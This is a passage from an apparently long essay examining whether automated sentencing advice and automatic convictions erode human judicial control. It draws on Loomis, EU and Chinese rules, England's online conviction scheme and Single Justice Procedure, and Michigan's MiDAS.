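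With c = 10 and D = 2, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 20%. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame from 10 to 5, she releases anyone whose risk is below 40%. She therefore releases a defendant with a risk of 30% because of the recommendation, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

The judge in the example has noticed that she can blame the legislature if something goes wrong. This differs from automation bias because she doesn't trust the software too much, so teaching her about its flaws might change nothing. She is still deciding, but partly for a reason that has nothing to do with the defendant.

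The two Kentucky studies are compatible if the recommendation had a strong effect at first and a weaker one later. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the same pattern in Virginia, which used a risk tool to identify offenders it could spare prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that the tool influenced sentences there less over time. The decline in both states is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. D'Amato expected human review of his computer to shrink.

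In both states, though, the software mostly recommended leniency, and judges usually attract more criticism for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. Lenient advice goes against that incentive, so its effect may fade sooner than that of harsh advice. The evidence on harsh advice is thin. Dane County's judges often rejected it, but the county was still testing the tool, and few of them can have thought they were expected to follow it.

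*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk tool, criticizes many researchers for assuming without evidence that officials tend to rely uncritically on such tools. The criticism is fair about risk scores, but it doesn't follow that judges would treat a recommended sentence the same way.

### The cost of disagreeing

A sentencing judge who sees a risk score learns how likely the offender is to reoffend, but she must still work out what that means in months. A recommended sentence is already in months, like the number on the dice, so it is a much more direct anchor. The field evidence on risk scores therefore probably understates how much sentence recommendations would influence judges. The miscalculated guidelines are more like sentence recommendations, and they did change the sentences judges gave.

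The effect of advice also depends on what happens to a judge who disagrees. In Dane County, she could ignore the recommendation. In Kentucky, she had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to a court officer on the phone was enough. It's unsurprising that judges often disagree when they have to give only a few words of explanation.

A duty to write reasons has a larger effect. If the software recommends 24 months to the five judges who would give the same burglar 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months, each may depart from it only by writing a justification that takes an afternoon. Judges A and E, who are 12 months away, might think this worthwhile. Judges B and D are only 6 months away and might sign the recommendation to save time, without being misled by the software or having an unusually high opinion of it. Three of the five would then impose exactly 24 months, and the burglar would serve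 six months less than Judge D thinks right.

Written reasons let an appeal court check the sentence, but requiring them only for departures makes it quicker to agree with the recommendation. If Judge B also had to justify 24 months in her own words, agreeing would be no quicker than disagreeing, and the recommendation would lose most of its unfair advantage. The software would also save less time, and saving time is often why a court wanted it.

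Career risk can push a judge to follow the software's advice more strongly than paperwork does. Albright describes how the Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed six people. Part of the criticism was that the bail hadn't matched the man's risk assessment. A judge who depends on re-election might conclude that a wrong decision is safer when the software agreed with it. The deviation warnings in some Chinese courts create similar pressure from within the judiciary.

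The consequences of accepting or rejecting advice can explain why an irrelevant number shifts sentences in a laboratory while real judges reject a carefully designed risk score. Participants in the dice experiment had no strong view and nothing to gain by resisting the number. American bail judges had formed habits over thousands of cases, had other information about the defendant, and could usually reject the score with almost no consequences. A court that recommended a specific sentence, required reasons only for departures, and counted each judge's departures would remove most of the protections that kept the measured effects small.

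Language models could make it even more work for judges to disagree with the advice they receive. Most of the tools in the field studies are simple checklists, and the Kentucky one added up points for yes-or-no answers. A current language model can write a complete draft judgment. A magistrate can sign the draft after a small edit if she agrees with it, but has to write her own if she disagrees. Studies of checklists from the 2010s are little help in predicting how judges will respond to such drafts.

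### The rule in *State v. Loomis*

Defenders of the aid view can point out that the law requires a human to make the decision. The best-known ruling on this is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included his scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The judge relied partly on these scores in sentencing him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision.

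Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. COMPAS's developer treats its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how COMPAS had calculated his scores. The scores also described groups of similar people, although he had a right to an individual sentence. The court rejected these arguments, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the report, and that the judge had the discretion and the other information needed to disagree with the scores.

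The ruling lets judges consider a risk score, but forbids them to use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They must explain what other factors support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge about five matters:

- The method is secret.
- The scores rest on data about groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual.
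- Nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The developers made it to help the prison authorities with decisions after sentencing.

A comment on *State v. Loomis* in the *Harvard Law Review* expresses doubt that the warnings will work. They don't indicate how strong the criticisms of the score are, so a judge can't tell whether to discount it by a tenth or ignore it. They also do nothing to reduce anchoring, which can affect even a judge who knows that the score is unreliable. The dice experiment supports the point about anchoring, since a warning could hardly make a number seem less relevant than having rolled it oneself. The comment also states that people rarely defy algorithmic recommendations, but later evidence from Dane County suggests that judges do so quite often.

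The duty to explain other factors is less strict than it looks. Suppose a judge would have given Loomis four years without the score and gave him six because of it. She could honestly cite his record and the danger of fleeing from the police in support of either sentence. An appeal court that read her reasons would find legitimate factors and no sign that the score had added two years. The court would find a breach if a judge wrote that she had chosen six years because of the score, but later judges would learn to leave that out of their reasons.

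Chief Justice Roggensack emphasised in a separate opinion that judges may *consider* COMPAS but not *rely* on it. The legal distinction is clear enough, but in practice whether a judge relied on the score depends on whether she would have chosen the same sentence without it, which she may not know herself.

### Europe's two rules

The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive (2016) governs how police forces, prosecutors and criminal courts handle personal data. Article 11 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him, unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. A member state could therefore authorise automatic fines and let people ask an official to look at them afterwards.

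The word "solely" largely excludes advisory software from the prohibition. A judge takes some part in the decision even by reading a recommended sentence for ten seconds and signing it. But if any human involvement were enough, an authority could escape the prohibition by employing someone to press a button. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines on the similar rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

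The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), which also concerned the General Data Protection Regulation. A German credit agency calculated scores automatically, and lenders decided whether to grant loans. The court held that the score could count as an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. This test depends on how much influence the software has, not just on who acts last. If courts read Article 11 in the same way, a recommended sentence that judges nearly always adopt could count as an automated decision even though a judge signed it. However, the court was interpreting a different law, and somebody would still have to prove that the judge had drawn strongly on the recommendation.

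The EU's AI Act (2024) classes AI systems as high-risk if judges use them to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a particular set of facts. Courts may use such systems, but developers and users must meet duties including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, aren't in this category. A calculator that only carries out rules written by people may not count as AI, so a hand-written sentencing grid could be exempt from duties that apply to a statistical model producing the same figure.

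Since February 2025, the Act has also banned anyone in the EU from using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

The preamble to the Act states that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". The binding text on oversight requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse the output. An override button would help to satisfy this duty even if no judge ever pressed it. The Act does more than *Loomis* did to address automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether a particular judge made up her own mind.

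The oversight duties for high-risk AI in courts don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a defendant who suspects that a judge merely signed a recommendation will have to rely on national law, the right to a fair trial and Article 11.

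### China's opinion and UNESCO's guidelines

The Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinion, the bluntest of these texts, bans AI from replacing a judge's decision and makes the judge responsible for the result. But it permits a great deal of assistance, including finding similar cases and drafting documents. Users may choose whether to use the software and may stop at any time.

Responsibility doesn't necessarily make judges more independent. A judge who will be blamed for an unusual sentence may find it safest to stay close to the recommendation, as in Albright's model. The opinion also lets courts use AI results as a reference for supervising judges, so a judge who has declined to consult the software might still have to answer for a sentence that it flags. The opinion provides no way to find out whether a judge who agreed with the software had thought about the case. It is also an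 instruction from the top of the court system, which a defendant can't easily enforce.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* in 2025. The guidelines advise courts to leave decisions to humans, check what AI systems produce, and let people contest decisions that AI has influenced. They allow courts to use AI for research, drafting and administration. They aren't binding, but they could be useful to a country writing its first rules on AI in courts. The right to contest a decision is the most practical part, because a defendant who knows what the software recommended can at least ask the judge why she agreed.

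### Telling a decision from a signature

Suppose two magistrates each agree with the software in 95 of 100 cases. One reads every file and would have made nearly all the same decisions without the software. The other reads only the recommendation and departs from it when she happens to notice something odd. Their records look identical, and both have complied with a rule that a human must decide.

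Frequently overriding an algorithm's advice doesn't prove good judgment either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it and others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. All of them exercised human control, but defendants from another state might have been better off with the algorithm's decision.

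A judge whose decisions are predictable may still be the one making them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied over 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. It set aside the decisions that no simple set of rules could explain. For 17 of the magistrates, a short series of questions about matters such as age and pending cases correctly predicted at least 85% of the rest. Individual magistrates decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but agreed with each other only about 55% of the time. Magistrates can evidently follow a formula without any software, and each may have a different one.

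Manchanda and colleagues couldn't explain the decisions in between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. They read the records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved a data error, charges in another county or some detail of the case that wasn't in the database. A magistrate who reads the file is most useful in such cases. These cases also suggest that checking whether judges notice when the software lacks something important is a better test than counting how often they depart from its advice.

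A court could test this in training by giving magistrates realistic files with a few deliberately wrong recommendations. Magistrates who read the files would catch most of the errors that those who read only the recommendations would miss. It would be wrong to do this to real defendants, but the court could withhold the recommendation at random in their cases, as Dane County did. That would measure the software's average influence, but it wouldn't show whether the software had changed any particular sentence.

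A court could check how the software's advice affects individual sentences by having the judge record a provisional sentence before she sees the recommendation. If she writes 18 months, sees 24 and imposes 21, the record shows that she moved halfway to the recommendation, and the defence can ask why. A judge could defeat this by guessing the recommendation and recording her guess, but she would at least have to think about the case enough to guess. The procedure would also use up some of the time the software is meant to save, so a court might reasonably use it for only a random sample of cases.

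## Convictions and penalties issued without a human decision

A magistrate who approves everything the software recommends still has to open each file and sign it. The fourth premise of the slippery slope argument is that legislatures drop this requirement for minor offences and then add more offences to the list. England and Wales are a good test of this premise because Parliament has passed a law that lets a person be convicted of an offence online without any magistrate seeing the case.

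### How an automatic online conviction would work

Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* sets out the procedure, which is called automatic online conviction. Suppose an inspector finds a passenger on a train without a ticket. The train company can offer her the procedure only if the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, has listed the offence in regulations that both Houses of Parliament have approved. The Act limits the list to summary offences, which only magistrates' courts try, and excludes any that carry a prison sentence. Children can't use the procedure.

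The company sends the passenger a written charge and a notice that explains the option. To accept, she sends an electronic message pleading guilty and agreeing to the conviction and the penalty. Under the Act, her acceptance is enough to convict her, so nobody then considers the case. If she declines, the case goes to a magistrate.

The fine comes from a table. In *The Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), a set of draft regulations, the Ministry of Justice put it at £66 for failing to produce a valid train ticket, £80 for the same offence on several tram and metro systems, and £123 for fishing with a rod but no licence. Each fine also carries a surcharge of 40% and up to £10 in compensation. The prosecutor decides how much compensation to claim within that limit and how much the passenger owes in prosecution costs, for which the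 Act sets no maximum. If the fare was £5 and the company charged £100 in costs, she would pay

£66 + £26.40 + £5 + £100 = £197.40.

The company that accused her would have chosen £105 of that. The £66 would be the same for everybody, which is 16.5% of weekly income for a passenger on £400 a week and 5.5% for one on £1,200. A magistrate can lower a fine for someone on a low income.

The ministry also planned a short cooling-off period in which the passenger could withdraw her agreement. The Act doesn't mention one, but it leaves court rules to determine when a conviction takes effect, so they could provide for one. She then has 28 days to pay.

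A magistrates' court can later set aside a conviction or penalty that it considers unjust. A single magistrate can set aside the conviction, but one who is inclined to refuse must pass the decision to a larger court where both sides can speak. The Act therefore provides for a human decision, but only after the conviction, and in practice mostly when somebody asks for it. A passenger who pleaded guilty because she misunderstood the form may never find out that she can ask the court to set her conviction aside.

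### From a consultation to an unused law

The government consulted the public on the idea in September 2016. The Ministry of Justice's formal response, *Transforming our justice system* (2017), records that 59% of the 280 respondents supported the principle and 20% opposed it. Fewer, 49%, supported applying it to the three starting offences and later extending it to others, including driving offences. Some respondents called the starting offences the "thin end of the wedge". The ministry replied that Parliament would have to approve any addition and that a number of road traffic offences might suit the procedure.

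The Law Society, which represents solicitors, didn't object to online convictions in principle but thought the trial offences were too few to test the system, the Law Society Gazette reports. According to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, it wanted the trial to use TV licence evasion instead. Its objection is a problem for anyone who favours starting small, because a very small trial reveals little about whether it is safe to expand.

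One of the ministry's arguments supports the critics. The ministry said the new procedure would apply only to cases that already needed very little from magistrates, since a single magistrate would otherwise decide most of them on paper. That paper procedure had begun only in 2015, so the ministry was using one reduction in human involvement to justify the next, much as a slippery slope argument from precedent predicts. But the ministry also wanted to free court time for harder cases, so it might have proposed the change even without the paper procedure.

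The first attempt to legislate failed for an unrelated reason. The Register's *Ministry of Justice scraps 'conviction by computer' law* (2017) reports that the government dropped the bill before that year's general election. A new bill revived the proposal in 2021. Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021) records an MP complaining that nothing in the bill required the testing the government had promised. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, asked for an independent pilot in its *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Part 2 Criminal Procedure HoL Second Reading* (2022). Parliament passed the bill in 2022, and *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* (2023) brought section 3 into force in November 2023.

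The law still needed a list of offences, so the government laid the draft regulations before Parliament on 4 December 2023. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) to the draft, the Ministry of Justice promised a review within two years "with a view to expanding the number of offences". It forecast that the scheme would at first lose £168,000 in income and that savings would come as ministers added more offences. Volokh's point about costs applies directly here. The scheme was not expected to pay for itself with three offences, so the ministry had a financial reason to extend it before anyone had been convicted under it.

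Ministers never made the regulations. The government withdrew the draft from both Houses on 23 January 2024, before either had voted (UK Parliament, *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)*, 2023). Gibbs (2025), in *Industrial-scale prosecution*, found no official explanation of why the scheme remained unused, and suggested that the government might be worried about the lack of legal safeguards. Earlier in January 2024, a television drama had revived public anger over the Post Office, which had prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software. That anger may have made it harder to win support for automatic convictions, but this is a guess.

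By late 2026 no new draft seems to have replaced the old one. The relevant sections were still part of the *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980* in August, so the procedure is in force but there is no offence to which it can apply. Meanwhile, the government has been adding human decision-makers. The Ministry of Justice's *Thousands step forward in record magistrate recruitment drive* reports almost 1,500 new magistrates in the first half of 2026 and a target of 21,000 in total by 2028/29.

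Ten years after the consultation, nobody has received an automatic online conviction. This counts against the claim that legislatures adopt automatic punishment quickly or inevitably. It is weaker evidence against the fear that they will adopt it eventually, because a future government could start the scheme with new regulations and one vote in each House.

### One magistrate and 780,383 prosecutions

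The paper procedure the ministry used for comparison is the Single Justice Procedure. One magistrate, usually an unpaid volunteer, sits at a computer with a legal adviser on call and decides cases without either side present. The procedure covers only offences that don't carry a prison sentence, such as speeding or watching television without a licence. Gibbs, whose charity Transform Justice campaigns to reform the procedure, reports 780,383 such prosecutions in 2024, more than half of all criminal prosecutions in England and Wales.

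A magistrate may get through a hundred of these cases in a day, which leaves 3.6 minutes for each if she works for six hours. In 73% of cases the accused enters no plea, and the magistrate then nearly always convicts. If that rate held in 2024, about 570,000 people entered no plea. Some people ignore the notice, but others may never receive it, because prosecutors send it by ordinary post and don't have to prove that it arrived.

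Automatic online conviction would have one advantage over conviction by a magistrate, since it could convict only people who replied and agreed, whereas a magistrate can convict someone whose side nobody has heard. But if the accused person writes to say she was in hospital, a magistrate has the power to respond. The online form would have no space for such an explanation, so she would have to choose the paper procedure or a hearing to give one.

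A prosecution may also begin without a human decision. Gibbs says that in many Single Justice cases nobody reviews the decision to prosecute or actively considers whether it is in the public interest. If a company charged people without these checks and they accepted online convictions, the accused would be the only person to make a decision about each case.

The Single Justice Procedure also shows how a list of offences can grow. It now covers at least 110, many of which ministers have added since 2015 through secondary legislation, the same kind of regulations that would extend automatic conviction. The number of prosecutions has more than doubled since 2016, the first full year, but it hasn't risen steadily. The Press and Journal gives 784,325 cases in 2019 and a record 787,403 in what was apparently 2023, so the total had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level.

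Cheaper procedures can also increase the number of people punished for an offence already on the list. Gibbs cites a review by the Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, which found that one train company brought eight times as many charges in the year it started using a new digital system for sending cases to court. The company may have had other reasons to prosecute more, but if the software contributed, it led the company to enforce the same law more strictly.

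During the pandemic, the government extended the procedure from offences such as not having a licence or a ticket to breaches of Covid-19 restrictions. These were poorly suited to quick decisions on paper, because the rules changed often and allowed people a "reasonable excuse", so an offence could depend on why somebody had left home. Gibbs reports that the courts service found errors in 10% of the cases it reviewed from two months, and that the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor, found errors in 28% of the cases in its own review.

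### The rail fare convictions

One of the largest known mistakes in English criminal justice happened even though a magistrate was present. In 2022 Christian Waters found the ticket machine at his station broken, travelled anyway, and was queuing to pay at his destination when an enforcement officer stopped him. The train company, Northern, eventually prosecuted him for fare evasion through the Single Justice Procedure. He pleaded not guilty and asked for help on an internet forum for rail users.

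Members of the forum noticed that the company had charged him under a section of the Regulation of Railways Act 1889 that the procedure didn't cover. The company dropped his case, but he kept writing to its managers, and his MP pressed them for an answer. After six months the managers told him the company had stopped using the procedure for that offence. Other train companies had made the same mistake. In August 2024 England's chief magistrate declared the convictions in a group of test cases void, and the courts have since had to quash about 59,000 convictions.

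Parliament decides which offences prosecutors may bring through the Single Justice Procedure, and this offence wasn't on the list. Gibbs points out that the companies prosecuted people illegally from 2018 to 2023, and that neither the magistrates nor the hundreds of legal advisers who supported them checked. Many of the companies used prosecutors with no legal qualifications. The magistrates presumably assumed that they were allowed to decide any case that appeared on their screens.

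A program that compared each charge with the list of permitted offences would have rejected all of these prosecutions, starting with the first in 2018. The 2022 Act allows online convictions only for listed offences, so a properly built system would have to make that comparison. But if someone had entered the list incorrectly, the program would have repeated the mistake as consistently as the magistrates did.

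People should handle unusual cases better than automated systems, but only if they notice what is unusual. Irish Legal News' *England: Pensioner convicted through dystopian fast-track procedure* reports that a magistrate convicted a pensioner in 2026 of keeping an uninsured car. She had written to the court that she understood her car was fully insured, and an error in the registration details probably caused the discrepancy. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency said it would look at her documents only after the Press Association drew attention to the case. It said it would try to overturn the conviction if the error explained the problem.

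Neither example shows how often magistrates catch mistakes. A magistrate who notices a good defence in a letter and dismisses the charge causes no scandal, and Gibbs found no data on how many defendants who plead not guilty are acquitted. A few minutes of one person's attention still seems a weak safeguard. The mistake in the rail cases was discovered because an accused person refused to plead guilty and found people who knew the law. Discovering mistakes in automatic convictions would depend on the same kind of persistence.

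### Speed cameras and Michigan's MiDAS

When Hunter predicted automated sentencing, he pointed out that people had got used to speed cameras. In England, a camera records the car and the police write to its registered keeper, who must name the driver. A driver who was moderately over the limit can usually take a course or accept a fixed penalty of £100 and three points on her licence. Neither is a conviction. If she disputes the allegation or doesn't pay, the police can prosecute her, often through the Single Justice Procedure.

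Police chiefs set the threshold for camera tickets openly, unlike the programmers in the speeding experiment. Their guidance is normally to start enforcement at 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Drivers who go much faster have to go to court. Under this arrangement, cameras have gone more than thirty years without gaining the power to convict or disqualify anyone, which is fairly good evidence that a limit on automatic penalties can hold.

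Fixed penalties have spread beyond traffic law. A 2001 Act allowed police officers in England to issue them for disorderly behaviour, and in 2004 ministers extended them to theft, which in practice meant minor theft from shops. Theft requires dishonesty, so fixed penalties are not limited to strict liability offences. An officer still had to decide whether to issue each notice, and paying it didn't result in a conviction.

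Michigan automated a much more serious decision, whether someone had committed fraud. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what people claiming benefits had reported with their employers' records. When the figures didn't match, the system sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer in time, it recorded that they had committed fraud. They then had to repay the money with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Someone accused of wrongly claiming $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, and the agency could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

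These were civil penalties, but fraud still depends on a person's state of mind. The system in effect treated a mismatch in the records and an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of intent to deceive. But the mismatch could be due to an employer's mistake, and the person could have missed the questionnaire because they had moved.

The agency first reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings that the system had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review in 2017 found errors in 85% of 40,195 automatic findings and 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though they may have handled cases with stronger evidence. But 44% is still very high, and it suggests that staff often accepted what the system flagged without checking it properly.

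Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015. That August, the agency stopped issuing fraud findings that no member of staff had reviewed, a practice that had lasted less than two years. The state settled the case in 2017 and began refunding people it had wrongly accused. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate lawsuit.

A useful way to compare these systems is by what happens to a person who doesn't reply.

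| System | Who decides that the person is guilty | If the person doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| Speed camera penalty | A court, unless the driver accepts the penalty | The police can prosecute |
| Single Justice Procedure | One magistrate | The magistrate nearly always convicts |
| Automatic online conviction | The accused, by accepting | The case goes to a magistrate |
| MiDAS, 2013 to 2015 | The software | The software recorded fraud |

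MiDAS was worse than automatic online conviction would be because it treated a failure to respond as proof of fraud. It also shows that looking only at legislation can miss the removal of human decisions. Michigan's agency could remove the human decision by how it set up a computer system, whereas English ministers would need Parliament to approve each offence.

### Consent, the prison bar and Parliament's vote

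Defenders of the aid view can say that automatic online conviction was designed with these dangers in mind. The accused has to agree to it, nobody can go to prison for a listed offence, and Parliament has to vote on every extension. The ministry also denied that a computer or algorithm would sentence anyone, since regulations would fix the fine in advance. This is a good answer to worries about control over the general level of punishment. Ministers would publish the £66 figure and Parliament would approve it, which makes it more democratic than an average of past sentences or one magistrate's habits.

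The consent is harder to assess because innocent people may have good reasons to plead guilty. Suppose a passenger would pay £200 if she accepted an online conviction. If she contests the charge, she loses a day's pay of £100, and she also has to pay £600 if the court convicts her. With a probability q of conviction, accepting is cheaper if

200 < 100 + 600q,

which means whenever q is above one in six. She would need to be more than 83% confident of an acquittal before it was worth going to court, even without paying a lawyer. Gibbs found one firm that charged from £495 for advice on a trial.

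Courts put similar pressure on people to plead guilty, so the software isn't the source of the problem. But online conviction would remove one chance to catch a mistaken plea, because a magistrate who reads "I'm guilty, but the machine was broken" can see that the defendant may not be guilty. The ministry's alternative was to warn defendants on screen of their right to a trial and make them confirm that they understood the consequences.

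Such warnings can be wrong. For more than two years, Transport for London stated on its website that intention was irrelevant to all its ticketing offences and that people might be guilty simply because they had no valid ticket. Gibbs explains that this was wrong for buses, where a passenger with a reasonable excuse has a defence. Some passengers with such an excuse may have pleaded guilty after reading the website.

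Transform Justice's *Briefing on the criminal justice aspects of the Judicial Review Courts Bill* (2021) objected that the process had no way to identify disabled defendants who might not understand the form, and that it would discriminate against people on lower incomes. Fair Trials' *Online guilty pleas* raises a similar concern about people who speak little English or have no access to legal advice. These are serious objections to treating a click as evidence of guilt, but they have less force for the many people who know they forgot to renew a fishing licence and would rather pay in five minutes than wait weeks for a magistrate to fine them.

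The bar on imprisonable offences is firmer because it is in the Act, so ministers can't change it by regulation. The Single Justice Procedure has had the same bar since 2015, and it is still in place. But the bar doesn't exclude every offence with a fault element. The man who rode the bicycle home from the library couldn't receive an online conviction for theft, but Parliament could allow one for the lesser, fine-only offence of taking a pedal cycle. He would have a defence if he believed that he had lawful authority or that the owner would have consented, but he might well plead guilty without knowing that the defence exists.

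Parliament's vote is the weakest of the three protections. MPs and peers can approve or reject such regulations but usually can't amend them, and they very rarely reject any. The growth of the Single Justice list shows how routine additions can become. The government stopped the first list of offences for automatic conviction in 2024, so Parliament has still never refused one.

### What would count as sliding

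Adding an offence doesn't always erode human control further. If ministers added a fourth ticket offence with a similar fine and the same consent requirement, people wouldn't give up any new kind of decision. Adding the bicycle offence would be different, because it depends on what somebody believed. Adding speeding outside a school would also be different if the law set the same fine at three in the afternoon as at three in the morning. Some respondents to the 2016 consultation used that example to argue that driving penalties needed a judge's discretion.

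To show a causal slippery slope, the critic would also need evidence that including the earlier offences helped to bring in the later ones. The ministry's memorandum supplies part of that evidence by tying future savings to a longer list of offences. If a review found that few people had used the scheme and ministers still extended it to recover their costs, that would be stronger evidence than if they had extended it because it worked well.

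There has been no scheme to expand, so the lack of expansion so far isn't evidence of a stable limit. A fair test would be to run the scheme with the three planned offences and publish how many people accepted, how many changed their minds, and how many later asked a court to set their convictions aside. The ministry promised the first two figures but not the third. The ministry would also need to contact a sample of those convicted to find out how many had a defence. If many did and Parliament removed the offence from the list, that would show the protections worked. The critics' prediction would also fail if, after ten years of use, the list still contained only simple offences and nobody could be convicted without agreeing to it.

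The most dangerous change would be for ministers to treat anyone who ignored the notice for 21 days as having accepted the online conviction. This might look like a small change, and ministers could correctly say that magistrates already convict nearly everyone who doesn't reply and that it would save magistrates a great deal of time. On the 2024 figures, it could affect up to 570,000 people a year if it covered every Single Justice offence. Parliament would have to pass a new Act, because the present one requires the accused to plead guilty and agree.

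## Whether the law is rewritten to suit the software

English ministers didn't need to redraft any offence for automatic online conviction, because whether someone had travelled without a ticket or fished without a licence was already a simple question of fact. The fifth premise of the slippery slope argument is that legislatures will change the definitions of other crimes, and the rules for punishing them, so that software can apply those too. If a legislature removed dishonesty from the definition of a crime, for example, a programmer would no longer have to decide what counts as dishonest.

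Rewriting the law to suit the software would be an unusual way to lose human control, since elected lawmakers would make the change themselves. Critics therefore have to explain why lawmakers would come to want it.

### From equitable to codified justice

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) offer such an explanation in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which favours standard rules. Most courts mix the two. For example, a magistrate practises codified justice when she takes a bicycle thief's fine from the sentencing grid, and equitable justice if she then lowers it because he returned the bicycle and apologised.

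Re and Solow-Niederman think technology changes what people want from the law, as well as prompting lawmakers to write new rules, according to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review recent work. They call this "Value Updating". Software makes codified justice, which follows fixed rules, cheap, while equitable justice, which considers someone's circumstances, still takes up a person's time. If a decision by fixed rules cost £200 and a full hearing cost £500, and software cut the first figure to £5, the full hearing would go from two and a half times the price to a hundred times, even if people valued mercy as much as before. The firms that sell the software also have a reason to publicise human judges' prejudices. As people come to value consistency more, courts buy more software, which shifts people's values further.

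Re and Solow-Niederman name four concerns about this cycle. The simplest is incomprehensibility, meaning people may be unable to follow how a decision came about.

Re and Solow-Niederman also warn of datafication, meaning that courts come to rely on whatever is recorded as data. Remorse and sincerity are hard to record, so they would count for less. The law could also stop adapting. Human judges read the news, change their minds and eventually retire, and Re and Solow-Niederman suggest that the US Supreme Court changed its outlook after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. They doubt that a machine would adapt in this way by itself.

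Comparing human judges with software may lead to disillusionment, a loss of respect for the judges. Re and Solow-Niederman admit that some of it would be deserved. But legislatures might then give judges less discretion, and able people might not want a job that had become technical support for a machine.

Finally, alienation means the public participates less in the law. Jury service teaches people how the law works and gives them some responsibility for it, though few enjoy it. Citizens could instead debate the program's rules, much as Americans can comment on draft regulations. Re and Solow-Niederman don't expect much from this, because few people comment now.

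### Murder without the malignant heart

The murder example comes from their discussion of datafication. They imagine AI adjudicators that decide criminal cases with substantial accuracy by focusing on measurable data. Defendants still raise moral questions, as the law allows, such as whether a killer had the "malignant heart" required for murder. A human has to judge this, and the better the rest of the system works, the more that human looks like a distracting inefficiency. A legislature could solve the problem by removing the moral element from murder and defining the crime in terms the software can handle.

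Such a reform could change who counts as a murderer. Suppose the new statute defines murder as a killing the killer prepared for, and lists buying a weapon and searching online for methods as proof of preparation. A man who picks up a friend's rifle, fires into a passing train for fun and kills a passenger would not be a murderer, because he prepared nothing. A woman who spends a week finding out how to end her dying husband's life, at his request, and then does so would be a murderer. If the statute required a malignant heart instead, a jury would probably convict the man of murder and acquit the woman of it.

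American law gives less weight to the killer's heart than the example does. California's penal code still uses the phrase "abandoned and malignant heart", but it applies to people who kill without intending to. Good motives don't usually save someone who kills on purpose from a murder conviction, so the woman could be guilty under current law. In *People v. Phillips* (1966), the California Supreme Court warned that jurors who heard the phrase might convict a man for having a bad character. California juries now consider whether he knew that he was endangering life and consciously disregarded the danger. Judges replaced the moral language long before AI could have been the reason, and they did it partly to protect defendants. But they kept the fault element, and a sensor can't detect what a man knew any more easily than the state of his heart.

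The example also dates from 2019, when most of the software in courts worked from tables of data. A current language model can read the witness statements and argue about whether the killing showed a malignant heart, so lawmakers have less need to delete the phrase. Re and Solow-Niederman considered the possibility of "coding equity" into machines, but thought people might not accept the result as equitable, and that it wouldn't by itself stop the drift toward codified justice. But language models might also create a new reason to simplify offences. A justice ministry that wants to check a model's verdicts needs test cases with agreed answers, and people agree more readily about whether a man bought a knife than about how wicked he was.

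Software that advises on bail or sentencing creates little pressure to redefine murder, because it starts from an existing charge or conviction. Software that decides guilt would create that pressure. Re and Solow-Niederman observe that AI has so far entered the stages before and after trial but not the trial itself, and they think the jury trial could become a rallying point for people who want to keep human judgment. However, they expect respect for juries to be among the values that change. They also concede that the law had already limited mercy in sentencing, and juries' freedom to acquit in defiance of the law, for the sake of codified justice.

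### Why Bagaric and Wolf welcome the change

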